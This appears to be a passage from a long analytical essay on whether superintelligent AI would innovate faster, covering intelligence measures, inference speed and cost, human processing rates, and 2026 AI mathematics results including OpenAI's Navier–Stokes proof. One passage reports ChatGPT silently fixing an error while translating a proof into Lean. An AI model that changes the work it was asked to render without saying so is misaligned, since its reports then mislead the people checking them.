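A high score does imply that an agent needs relatively little data, though, because agents that learn in fewer rounds collect more reward. Suppose each experiment on a new glue takes a month, and a machine needs five experiments where chemists need twenty. The machine saves fifteen months even if it thinks no faster than they do. This is probably the best argument, without assuming anything about hardware, that quality leads to speed. The argument only works if the machine can plan each experiment in a reasonable time, which the measure doesn't guarantee.

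### What the score can't settle

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible score. In each round it considers every environment that fits what has happened so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can do this exactly, and a program that tried would never finish choosing its first action. In this extreme case, the most intelligent agent possible would have an innovation rate of zero.

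Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one must rule out all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it difficult to turn the definition into a practical test. Legg and Hutter had suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also takes a program's running time into account. That measure would count the running time of the environment's program, but it would not limit how long the agent could take.

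The score also depends on the "reference machine", which is roughly the programming language used to measure the length of programs. A description that is short in one language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter recognised this, but expected switching between simple reference machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if the choice of reference machine is unrestricted, it can determine whether an agent scores near the top or near the bottom. They described an environment in which the first action AIXI would choose leads to no reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. On a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores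 at least 0.999. A reference machine can also be chosen so that an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to pick out the natural ones, so the measure cannot give an entirely objective ranking.

Other critics object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score depends almost entirely on performance in environments with a complexity below 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex than that. This matters for innovation because an accurate description of a working laboratory would surely need far more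 than 100 bits, so an agent with a nearly perfect score could be hopeless in one.

### Superintelligence as perfect prediction

A more recent proposal uses the same mathematics to build a test that people can run. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London, who led the work, describes superintelligence as a system that flawlessly abstracts the key features of data and predicts whatever can be predicted. It would have to be "superhuman and flawless", so humans can't be superintelligent. Zenil considers compression, or finding a short description of a lot of data, to be the core of science. Astronomers, for instance, replaced long lists of planetary positions with a few laws of motion.

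In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) gave language models 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s and asked for a formula that reproduced each one. A correct formula that captures a pattern earns up to one point, a list of the positions of the 1s up to a tenth of a point, and a plain copy of the sequence up to a hundredth. The exact score depends on how much the answer compresses the sequence.

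ChatGPT-4.5 did best among the language models, averaging 0.042 by listing positions every time. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 got every sequence wrong and scored zero. The team's own method, which draws on a huge collection of small programs run in advance, has a perfect score of 1.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from superintelligence and that newer versions are often worse than older ones. The evidence for a decline is weak. By their own account, ChatGPT-4.5's lists involved no abstraction, so a drop from 0.042 to zero can't show that later versions lost the ability to abstract. A short sequence may also have no pattern, and then copying it out could be the best answer. The perfect score they report for their own method is "by design", since the method that earned it also measures how well an answer compresses a sequence.

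The test is a poor guide to innovation in any case. Nautilus reports that a ChatGPT model, perhaps a newer version than those tested, had recently supplied the main idea for solving a 60-year-old mathematical problem. Zenil attributes this to developers connecting such systems to tools for step-by-step logic, so that they are no longer pure language models. That may be right, but the distinction doesn't matter to someone who wants the problem solved. Conversely, the method with the perfect score couldn't run a laboratory. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at their test and still lack common sense and goal-directed behaviour.

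Their framework does involve time in one respect, arguing that a theory amounts to comprehension only if it predicts events faster than the events happen. A tide table is useless if it takes until after high tide to work out. But this requirement compares the predictor's speed with the tide's, not with that of other predictors. A machine that needed a month to forecast next year's eclipse would pass, even if an astronomer could do it in an hour.

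### From short tasks to long projects

Even if a definition includes both quality and speed, someone has to test whether a real machine meets it. Short tests are much cheaper than long ones, so most of the evidence will come from tasks that take minutes or hours. Research projects often take years, and a machine that outperforms humans on every short test may not outperform them on a project that lasts a year.

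Suppose a research assistant makes a serious mistake on 2 per cent of working days but later catches 95 per cent of those mistakes. A machine makes one on 1 per cent of days but catches half of them. The machine makes fewer mistakes, but it leaves one uncorrected on 0.5 per cent of days, compared with 0.1 per cent for the assistant. Over a year of 250 working days, the assistant has about a 78 per cent chance of finishing without an uncorrected mistake, and the machine about 29 per cent. Running the machine twelve times as fast would finish the work in a month, but its chance of finishing without an uncorrected mistake would still be about 29 per cent.

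The best strategy can also depend on how long a project lasts. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round, while the other spends 80 rounds exploring, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 points and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up after about 640 rounds, so a 100-round test would not show that it is the better choice for a project of 1,000 rounds.

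Legg and Hutter chose not to build a fixed planning horizon into their measure because, for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

None of this contradicts the claim that an ASI outperforms humans at every task, because noticing last month's mistake and running a ten-year study of soil erosion are also tasks. A machine that was better than humans at tasks of every length would have none of these weaknesses. But a company may announce such a machine on the basis of tests that lasted only a few hours.

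### One machine against a community

A machine that outperforms every individual may still fall behind a large group, as in the airliner example, and in research the gap may be wider than the number of people suggests. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study how cultures evolve, argued that inventions owe less to lone geniuses than to networks of people who pass on, combine and gradually improve one another's ideas. They argued that the rate of innovation depends on how many people are connected, how accurately they learn from each other, and how much they differ in what they try. The AI researcher François Chollet argued similarly in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that no single human brain has ever designed anything more intelligent than itself, and that much of human ability lies outside the brain,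 in tools, books and institutions. If so, one brilliant machine would add only one contributor, though a very able one, to a very large collective effort.

This is a good argument against expecting a single copy to outpace science, but operators can make more copies, and the copies can form a community too. They could also use the tools and libraries people have already built. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that a society of ASIs would eventually develop its culture much faster than humans do, because its members could share what they learn in full, without the limits of speech and writing. Identical systems could even combine the changes each makes to its internal settings as it learns.

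By Muthukrishna and Henrich's conditions, such a community would be enormous and would pass on knowledge with hardly any loss, but it would be weak on variety. Ten thousand identical copies are likely to find the same idea promising and overlook the same flaw. Operators could counter this by training the copies on different material or giving them different aims. Genewein and colleagues also mention that watching someone else's experience is sometimes not enough to learn how to make decisions. For example, a copy that studied recordings of a potter at work might not learn when to stop adding water until it had ruined some pots of its own.

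Machines that can share everything may also have less need to work out what is essential. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by N. Lawrence that humans form deep, general ideas partly because they can communicate so little at a time. Training on human writing seems to give machines many of our abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether this is enough.

### How many copies, and at what price

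If copies can form a community, the comparison with human science depends on how many there are. Suppose a field employs 100,000 researchers, and a company runs 10,000 copies of a machine, each doing a good researcher's work five times as fast. The copies do as much work as 50,000 people, so they progress at half the speed of the field, even though every copy outperforms every person.

How many copies the company can run depends on their price. If a researcher costs 200,000 dollars a year and a copy costs a million, a copy costs as much as the five people it matches. It wouldn't yet satisfy the survey definition, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. If copies become ten times cheaper, the same budget of 10 billion dollars pays for 100,000 copies, enough to do the work of 500,000 people. The copies are no more intelligent than before, but together they go from half the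 speed of the human field to five times its speed.

Such a fall in price could happen quickly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take about 20 months. They warn that more advanced systems may need much more computation, so the price of the best available researcher could fall more slowly or even rise.

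"Faster than humans" can also mean different things once people and machines work together. The table shows the amount of work in each case, measured in human researchers.

| | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Machines alone | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| People and machines together | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| Machines alone, relative to people alone | 0.5 times | 5 times |
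| Together, relative to people alone | 1.5 times | 6 times |
| Machines alone, relative to both together | 0.33 times | 0.83 times |

With 10,000 copies, the machines are slower than people working alone, but the field as a whole moves 50 per cent faster with them. Whether cures arrive sooner depends on this combined speed. With 100,000 copies, the machines are much faster than people working alone, but still slower than people and machines together. They would match the combined speed only if people had nothing left to add, which is the "human obsolescence" standard that Genewein and colleagues decided against. Adding the two speeds assumes that people don't slow the machines down, for instance by insisting on reading every result before the next step.

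The figures depend on what "five times as fast" means. If a person works 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and a copy is five times as fast per hour and never stops, 10,000 copies do the work of about 219,000 people instead of 50,000. They then outpace the field without any fall in price. The count also leaves out the duplication penalty, since it is based on twice as many researchers making twice as much progress.

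A more serious limitation is that the count treats all research as interchangeable, when one insight can be worth more than any number of lesser ones. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues give the example of Mercury, whose orbit drifts in a way that Newton's laws don't fully explain. Astronomers could have kept adding corrections to the Newtonian calculation indefinitely, but Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the drift without any special adjustment. Doubling the number of people working on corrections would have produced more corrections, but perhaps not general relativity.

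The count underestimates a machine that has ideas no human would ever have, since a single slow copy might achieve more than the whole field. It may overestimate a machine that is merely a fast and competent researcher, because 50,000 competent researchers can all miss the same idea. The count's usefulness also depends on what the field needs. Cataloguing the beetles of a rainforest mostly takes a lot of labor, so a simple count works fairly well, but it helps very little in predicting when a problem like Mercury's orbit will be solved.

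## How much faster digital machines can think

The figure of five times human speed in the last example was only an assumption. A computer's parts work millions of times faster than a brain's, but the whole machine loses most of that advantage by the time it finishes a thought.

### Neurons and processors

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the classic comparison from Bostrom's 2014 book. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less. Processors can communicate at the speed of light, about 2.5 million times as fast.

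Bostrom's examples of fast minds use smaller factors. His thesis-writing mind runs at ten thousand times normal speed, and another runs a million times as fast as a brain. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes a passage saying that the second mind would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours multiplied by a million is just over 900 years, so the figure is about right.

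The speed of light would limit the size of such a mind. A neuron that fires 200 times a second has 5 milliseconds between firings. At a million times the speed it would have 5 nanoseconds, in which light travels 1.5 metres. If signals have to cross the whole machine between firings, the machine can't be wider than that. Bostrom calculates that an electronic mind could be as big as a dwarf planet and still send a signal between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds, but that delay is typical of a brain. Designers can use fast signals to make a mind larger or quicker, but increasing one limits the other.

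### Why the clock ratio is not a thinking ratio

The ratio of ten million also leaves out how much a brain does in each step. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that people recognise things in a fraction of a second, although neurons are slow. The brain must therefore do this in about a hundred steps or fewer, with a vast number of neurons working at once in each step. Bostrom makes the same point and says a few dozen steps may be enough.

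He sees this as a weakness of brains, because many useful calculations can't be divided up. In long division, for example, each digit depends on the one before, so a billion neurons are little help and a pocket calculator is much faster. But for tasks that divide well, such as recognising a face, the brain makes up for much of its slowness by doing many things at once.

A language model's speed advantage over a person can be much smaller than its hardware's advantage in clock speed. Language models write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. A person talking at an ordinary pace produces about 4 tokens a second, which leaves 250 milliseconds for each token, enough time for a neuron to fire at most 50 times. If a model produces 100 tokens a second, it has 10 milliseconds for each, in which a 2-gigahertz processor goes through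 20 million cycles. The processor therefore uses 400,000 times as many cycles per token as a neuron has chances to fire, so a clock that is ten million times as fast makes the model only 25 times as fast as the speaker.

This is roughly the loss of speed that Good warned of. However, the chips spend many of those 20 million cycles waiting for data rather than calculating.

### How a language model produces a token

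A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a stack of layers. To produce a token, the model passes the latest token through all the layers in order, using what it has stored about the earlier text. It then adds the new token to the text and starts again at the first layer, so it must finish each token before it can begin the next.

Each layer also contains four large multiplications that normally have to happen in sequence, according to *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025). A model with 80 layers, such as Meta's Llama 2 70B, therefore needs 320 of them for every token.

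A chip has to fetch the parameters from its memory before it can multiply anything. Seventy billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, the chip in most of Erdil's calculations, reads at most 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading all the parameters would take one chip 42 milliseconds. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the model would produce only 24 tokens a second.

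Engineers can get around this by dividing the parameters among several chips, which read their shares at the same time. But the chips then have to combine their partial results after each multiplication, like clerks who each add up part of a column and can't start on the next column until they have pooled their subtotals. In a simple version of Erdil's model, the time per token is the reading time plus the time for these exchanges:

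$$t = \frac{p\,P}{N\,B} + 2\,L\,r\,h\left(\sqrt{N}-1\right)$$

- t is the time per token.
- p is the number of bytes per parameter, and P is the number of parameters.
- N is the number of chips, and B is the speed at which each chip reads its memory.
- L is the number of layers, and r is the number of exchanges per layer, here 4.
- h is the time a message takes from one chip to the next, about a millionth of a second.

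The square root appears because engineers cut each block of parameters both lengthways and crossways, so an exchange only involves about √N chips. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, the formula gives these results:

| Chips | Reading memory (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 219 |
| 25 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 235 |
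| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

With more than about 26 chips, the model gets slower because the extra exchanges take more time than the added chips save on reading, so spending more money can't make this model faster on these chips.

Real systems are slower still, because each exchange takes time to set up. Erdil puts this setup time at 6.8 microseconds. Light travels two kilometres in that time, so the speed of light accounts for little of the delay. His fuller model gives a maximum of 152 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, even with the parameters stored in half the space.

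These delays also show how far language models are from Bostrom's examples. Ten thousand times a speaker's 4 tokens a second would be 40,000 tokens a second, or 25 microseconds per token. That is enough time to set up three exchanges, but the 80-layer model needs 320 for each token. Bostrom was describing a copy of a brain on hardware that doesn't exist yet, and someone may invent a design with far fewer delays. But buying more of today's chips would not be enough to reach his speedups.

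### Larger models are slower

Erdil's calculations also suggest that, as a rule of thumb, a model's maximum speed falls with the square root of its size, so a model nine times as large is about a third as fast. If a model with 8 billion parameters can generate 400 tokens a second, one with 70 billion should reach about 135 and one with 405 billion about 56. These figures fit the speeds that the leading services on Nvidia chips had reached by 2024.

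If superintelligence needs much larger models, the rule weakens premise 4, because a model with a hundred times as many parameters would take ten times as long per token on the same kind of hardware. It might still finish sooner if it needed fewer tokens, just as an expert often solves in two lines a problem that takes a student two pages.

The rule applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of them for each token. Erdil's maximum for one of these, DeepSeek-V3, is 215 tokens a second, compared with 122 for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters.

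Developers can also make a large model faster by letting a small one guess ahead. The small model quickly drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which it can do because it already has the whole draft. It keeps the tokens up to the first one it rejects, and replaces that one. If the large model accepts each token with a probability of 80 per cent, a draft of five tokens yields on average

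$$\frac{1-0.8^5}{1-0.8} \approx 3.4$$

tokens per pass. The rule for rejecting tokens ensures that the large model's choices are just as likely as if it had written everything itself, so the quality doesn't suffer. According to Erdil, this method can roughly double the speed at the same cost. It works best on predictable text, which suggests that it helps least where a researcher's next step would surprise everyone.

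### Why speed costs more than copies

A chip takes almost as long to read a model's parameters for one user as for a hundred, so companies process many requests together. By Erdil's figures, an H100 can do the arithmetic for about 300 requests in the time it needs to read the parameters once, so serving one user at a time would leave over 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity idle. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6.

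When several chips share the work, though, large batches slow every user down, because the chips have to exchange results for every request in the batch. To serve one user faster, a provider has to use smaller batches or more chips, and both raise the price of each token.

The price per token can rise steeply with speed. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil estimates that a sensible arrangement is 8 chips serving 58 requests at once, each at 61 tokens a second, for 1.31 dollars per million tokens. Reaching the maximum of 122 tokens a second takes 48 chips working on a single request. At his rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, this costs about 219 dollars per million tokens, or 167 times the price for twice the speed. A provider could presumably get most of the extra speed for much less by stopping a little short of the maximum.

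Those 48 chips could instead form six groups of 8 and run 348 copies at 61 tokens a second each, half the speed of a single copy running on all 48. The single fast copy is likely to be the better choice only for work that can't be divided up, such as a long proof.

New hardware seems to change this only slowly. Erdil estimates that each generation of Nvidia chips raises the speed at a given price by about 25 per cent, and that doubling the memory speed alone shortens the time per token by 20 per cent or less. Groq's specialised chips for language models had up to 24 times the memory speed of Nvidia's H100, but in early 2024 Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia chips. Specialised chips have had more than two years to improve since then, so this may not be the limit.

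As computation gets cheaper, companies will therefore probably be able to run many more copies of a model before they can run much faster ones. The main exception is progress that lets a smaller model do the work of a larger one. By the square-root rule, a model with a ninth of the parameters is three times as fast, and it is also much cheaper to run.

### How fast people are

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements of human speed made over most of a century and found that people process about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An advanced typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

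*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that this rate counts only what changes the outcome of the task, such as which key someone hits but not how hard they hit it. By the same measure, a language model producing 100 tokens a second reaches about 375 bits a second.

Slow fingers do not seem to be the main limit on how fast people type. Zheng and Meister tested this with people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits a second, without having to carry out the solution while he studied it. If fingers were the main obstacle, he should have been much faster than a typist, but he was not. This is good evidence that a better keyboard, or an implant that replaced it, would not speed people up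 much.

The table compares people with the speeds that language models had reached by 2024, at three-quarters of a word per token.

| | Words per minute | Compared with a speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced typist | 120 | 0.75 times |
| Narrator of a presentation | 160 | 1 |
| Reader | 340–540 | 2 to 3 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,500 | 16 times |
| Llama 3 70B | 6,800 | 42 times |
| Llama 3 8B | 18,000 | 113 times |

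The human figures come from Zheng and Meister, who put reading at 28 to 45 bits a second. The model speeds come from Erdil. The largest of the three models is generally the most capable, but it is also the slowest. Newer chips have probably raised all three speeds, but making a large model a thousand times faster than a person would take far more than the improvements Erdil describes.

Words per minute and bits per second both measure output, which can be a poor guide to thinking. A chess player who considers 30 possible moves for ten minutes and then plays one has expressed about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, but she has clearly done more thinking than that. By Zheng and Meister's figures, a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as a whole person expresses, and the senses take in about a billion. Nobody has explained what all the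 other neurons are needed for. If we can infer so little about a brain's speed from the speed of its neurons, we shouldn't expect to infer much about an artificial mind's speed from the speed of its transistors.

### Time to finish the same work

For research, the relevant comparison is how long a person and a model take to finish the same piece of work. That time depends on how many tokens each needs as well as how fast each runs. If a person thinks at the equivalent of 4 tokens a second, a problem that takes them 50 minutes uses 12,000 tokens. A model running at 100 tokens a second might need the same number or many more.

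| Tokens the model needs | Time | Compared with the person |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 2 minutes | 25 times as fast |
| 120,000 | 20 minutes | 2.5 times as fast |
| 600,000 | 100 minutes | Half as fast |

A model may need more tokens because it writes out steps that a person would skip, follows more dead ends, or checks everything twice. If the extra tokens go to ten independent attempts, ten copies of the model can make them at the same time and finish in 2 minutes, at ten times the cost. If each attempt builds on what went wrong in the last one, the model needs the full 20 minutes.

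A fair test would time machines and a stated group of people, such as experts or beginners, on the same tasks, from the first instruction to a result of the same quality. Some well-known figures do not come from such a test. The "time horizons" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measure how long tasks take people, not how long they take the machine. Genewein and colleagues mention a conversion of Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. To work out how much faster this was than human work, one would need to know how long a human team would take to do the same conversion.

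### Advantages other than speed

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence: faster internal processing, faster input and output, larger memory, the ability to move between computers, copying without loss, and sharing of experience. All six grow with more or better computers.

Faster input may be the most useful of these for a researcher. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, although they write only a few thousand words a minute. Reading is faster because the whole text is available from the start, so the model can process all the words at the same time, whereas it has to write one token at a time. A machine searching 500 papers for every reported side effect of a drug could therefore outpace a human reviewer by much more than its writing speed suggests.

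Digital machines can also hold much more in memory than humans can. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five items, and cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, far less than a low-end smartphone. A machine can keep a whole legal case in view at once, including a clause and the testimony hundreds of pages later that it contradicts.

A large working memory is expensive, however. Erdil calculates that when Mistral Large 2 is processing a text of 100,000 tokens, it has to read 36 gigabytes of stored results for every new token, on top of its parameters. This alone costs about six dollars per million tokens. Clever design can reduce the problem a lot. DeepSeek-V3, for example, stores its results in about a sixth of the space.

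Because software doesn't depend on a particular computer, operators can move a system to a faster machine when one becomes available. They can also pause it and resume later without any loss. A system studying how cheese ripens could stop for three months while its computer ran something else, then continue as if no time had passed. People can't pause like this, although most would do other work while they waited.

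Copying programs and sharing what they learn increases throughput more than serial speed. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that combine their databases every hour, so that each knows what all the others have just learned. He notes that this requires a common format, which the first copies of human brains probably wouldn't have. He also expects copies with the same goal to avoid much of the friction in human organisations. They plausibly wouldn't compete for promotions or credit, but they can still disagree about which experiment to try next.

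Digital machines have drawbacks too. Genewein and colleagues point out that analogue computation could in principle use less energy, and that a digital system has to convert signals whenever it interacts with the physical world. High energy use limits how many copies of a machine its owners can run, but neither drawback makes the machine slow.

### Whether speed brings insight

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever arrive at a human insight. After a thousand years of dog life, it might still not understand algebra. If so, making a mind faster does not give it abilities it lacks.

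Vinge's example is convincing for dogs, but it doesn't apply to a machine that already does research as well as people. Human scientists have new ideas if they get enough time, so a machine with the same abilities and more time should have more of them. The example does matter for problems that no human could ever solve. Extra speed may not help a human-like mind with those, just as it wouldn't help the dog, and only a different kind of mind would.

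AI systems may also resemble the dog in one respect while surpassing people in most others. Genewein and colleagues discuss this possibility as the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis their co-author Alexander Lerchner put forward. Current models learn mainly from human writing, in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. According to the hypothesis, models can combine these concepts brilliantly but can't form fundamentally new ones, because that requires experiencing the world directly. If so, they may be superhuman only in speed and memory.

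To illustrate this, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, we can't infer how fast AI would move beyond people from how fast it has caught up with them on tests, because it has been catching up by learning what people already know.

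The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks, because no one living before Newton could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. That discovery took more than two centuries, many scientists and much better telescopes. A fairer test is whether the model could take the next step, such as inventing calculus, given the problems and observations Newton had. If it could take each step in turn, with new observations along the way, it might eventually reach relativity as people did. Nobody can run the test as described, because far too little text survives from before Newton to train a modern model.

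Some evidence from existing systems also counts against a strict barrier. Genewein and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to write and improve programs and have found mathematical constructions and algorithms that go beyond their training data. But a better way to multiply matrices still uses the concept of a matrix, so these results don't settle whether a machine could have come up with that concept.

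Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways past the barrier. Developers could train systems to learn from interaction with the world rather than mainly from text. Alternatively, a large group of fast systems might achieve far more than people can, even if no single system got beyond human concepts. Even with the barrier in place, it may matter less in the second case, because most research doesn't need a new fundamental concept. For example, a chemist who wants a glue that sets underwater can make a lot of progress with textbook chemistry, and would benefit from an assistant that could quickly think through a thousand recipes.

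## Fast research in mathematics and software

Faster thinking should matter most in mathematics and software, because thinking makes up nearly all of the work and computers can do much of the checking. A mathematician doesn't have to wait for a physical process to finish, and a programmer can test a new sorting routine seconds after writing it. If machines that think faster don't innovate faster in these fields, they are unlikely to do so in medicine or engineering.

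### Propose, test and keep what works

In much of the fastest machine research, one program proposes a candidate, such as a chess move, a piece of code or a step in a proof, and another program tests it. The system keeps the candidates that do well and uses them to produce the next ones. To run quickly, this process needs an automatic test that can judge many candidates in a short time.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started with the rules of chess and no human games. It played against itself, using a neural network to identify promising moves and a search to explore where they led. The network then learned to predict the moves the search selected and which player would win, so AlphaZero played better in the next games. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. Testing took very little time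 or effort because the rules determine who has won.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applied the loop to computer programs. A language model generates changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the best versions serve as examples for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969 required. But somebody has to write the evaluator first, which is easy when it only has to count multiplications and much harder when it has to score how illuminating a theory is.

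The systems of 2026 do the same with proofs, which they usually test in Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a Lean proof against basic rules of logic. The kernel rejects flawed arguments, even though a language model may produce thousands of them, so mathematicians can trust a proof that passes without trusting the model that wrote it.

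### Problems with known answers and open problems

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest level. Epoch also has a set of 68 open problems called FrontierMath Erdős. Astra solved two of these (3 per cent) on the fixed budget, and reportedly five (7 per cent) across all attempts.

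The Tier 4 problems were written with known answers, so existing methods must be enough to solve them. Nobody knows this about an open problem, which may need an idea that is decades away or have no solution. Astra's low score on the 68 open problems shows that we can't infer how fast a machine will make discoveries from how well it does on an exam. It doesn't show that Astra is worse than human mathematicians, since people had solved none of the 68.

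International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave a stronger, unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent. It may have solved more, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

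Even a low success rate can mean fast progress if each attempt takes little computation. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, all 4,000 attempts would take 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each family. A company that ran a thousand attempts at once would finish in half a day, but this only helps if someone can tell the successes from the failures.

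### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth under these equations or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that the speed can grow in this way. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up while its energy stays finite.

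OpenAI asked some groups of AI agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding system, to share the most useful ideas from each group with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

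The agents produced about 130 billion tokens in those 88 hours. If 10,000 of them worked throughout, each averaged 41 tokens a second, only about ten times as fast as a person talks, and together they matched 100,000 people talking at once. One agent working alone at 41 tokens a second would have needed a century. The result therefore came quickly much more because many agents worked in parallel than because each one was fast. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at 6 to 10 million dollars, based on OpenAI's public prices.

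These 88 hours should be compared with the time people would have taken from September 2026 onwards, which is unknown but might have been months rather than decades. Comparing them with the roughly 90 years for which the problem had been open would be misleading, because the agents could read what mathematicians had published in that time and people were already close to a solution. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved.

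People also chose the problem, partly in response to a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI started work after hearing the rumour, and later traced it to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was public.

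### What the Lean proof confirms

The Brown University mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected and that the consensus was that the theorem is correct. But James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof in the 166-page paper.

The Lean code doesn't show that the paper's argument is right, either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate the problem with a simple exercise, to prove that

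$$x^3-x^2-x+1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1.$$

They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which we can check by setting x = 0, where the first gives −1 and the second gives 1. When they asked for a Lean version of their proof, ChatGPT corrected the mistake without saying so. The code compiled, but this did not confirm the original proof.

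They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point, the paper claims to control a function and its first *m* derivatives (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on) using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs *m* + 5, and it uses a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code can't be used to confirm that the paper is correct, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

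Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. The theorem has therefore been checked, but mathematicians who want to reuse its methods must choose between a paper that Lean hasn't verified and code that is hard to read.

### The 722 manuscripts

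OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts on 6 October. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI calls the collection raw research data and acknowledges that results without a Lean proof may contain errors.

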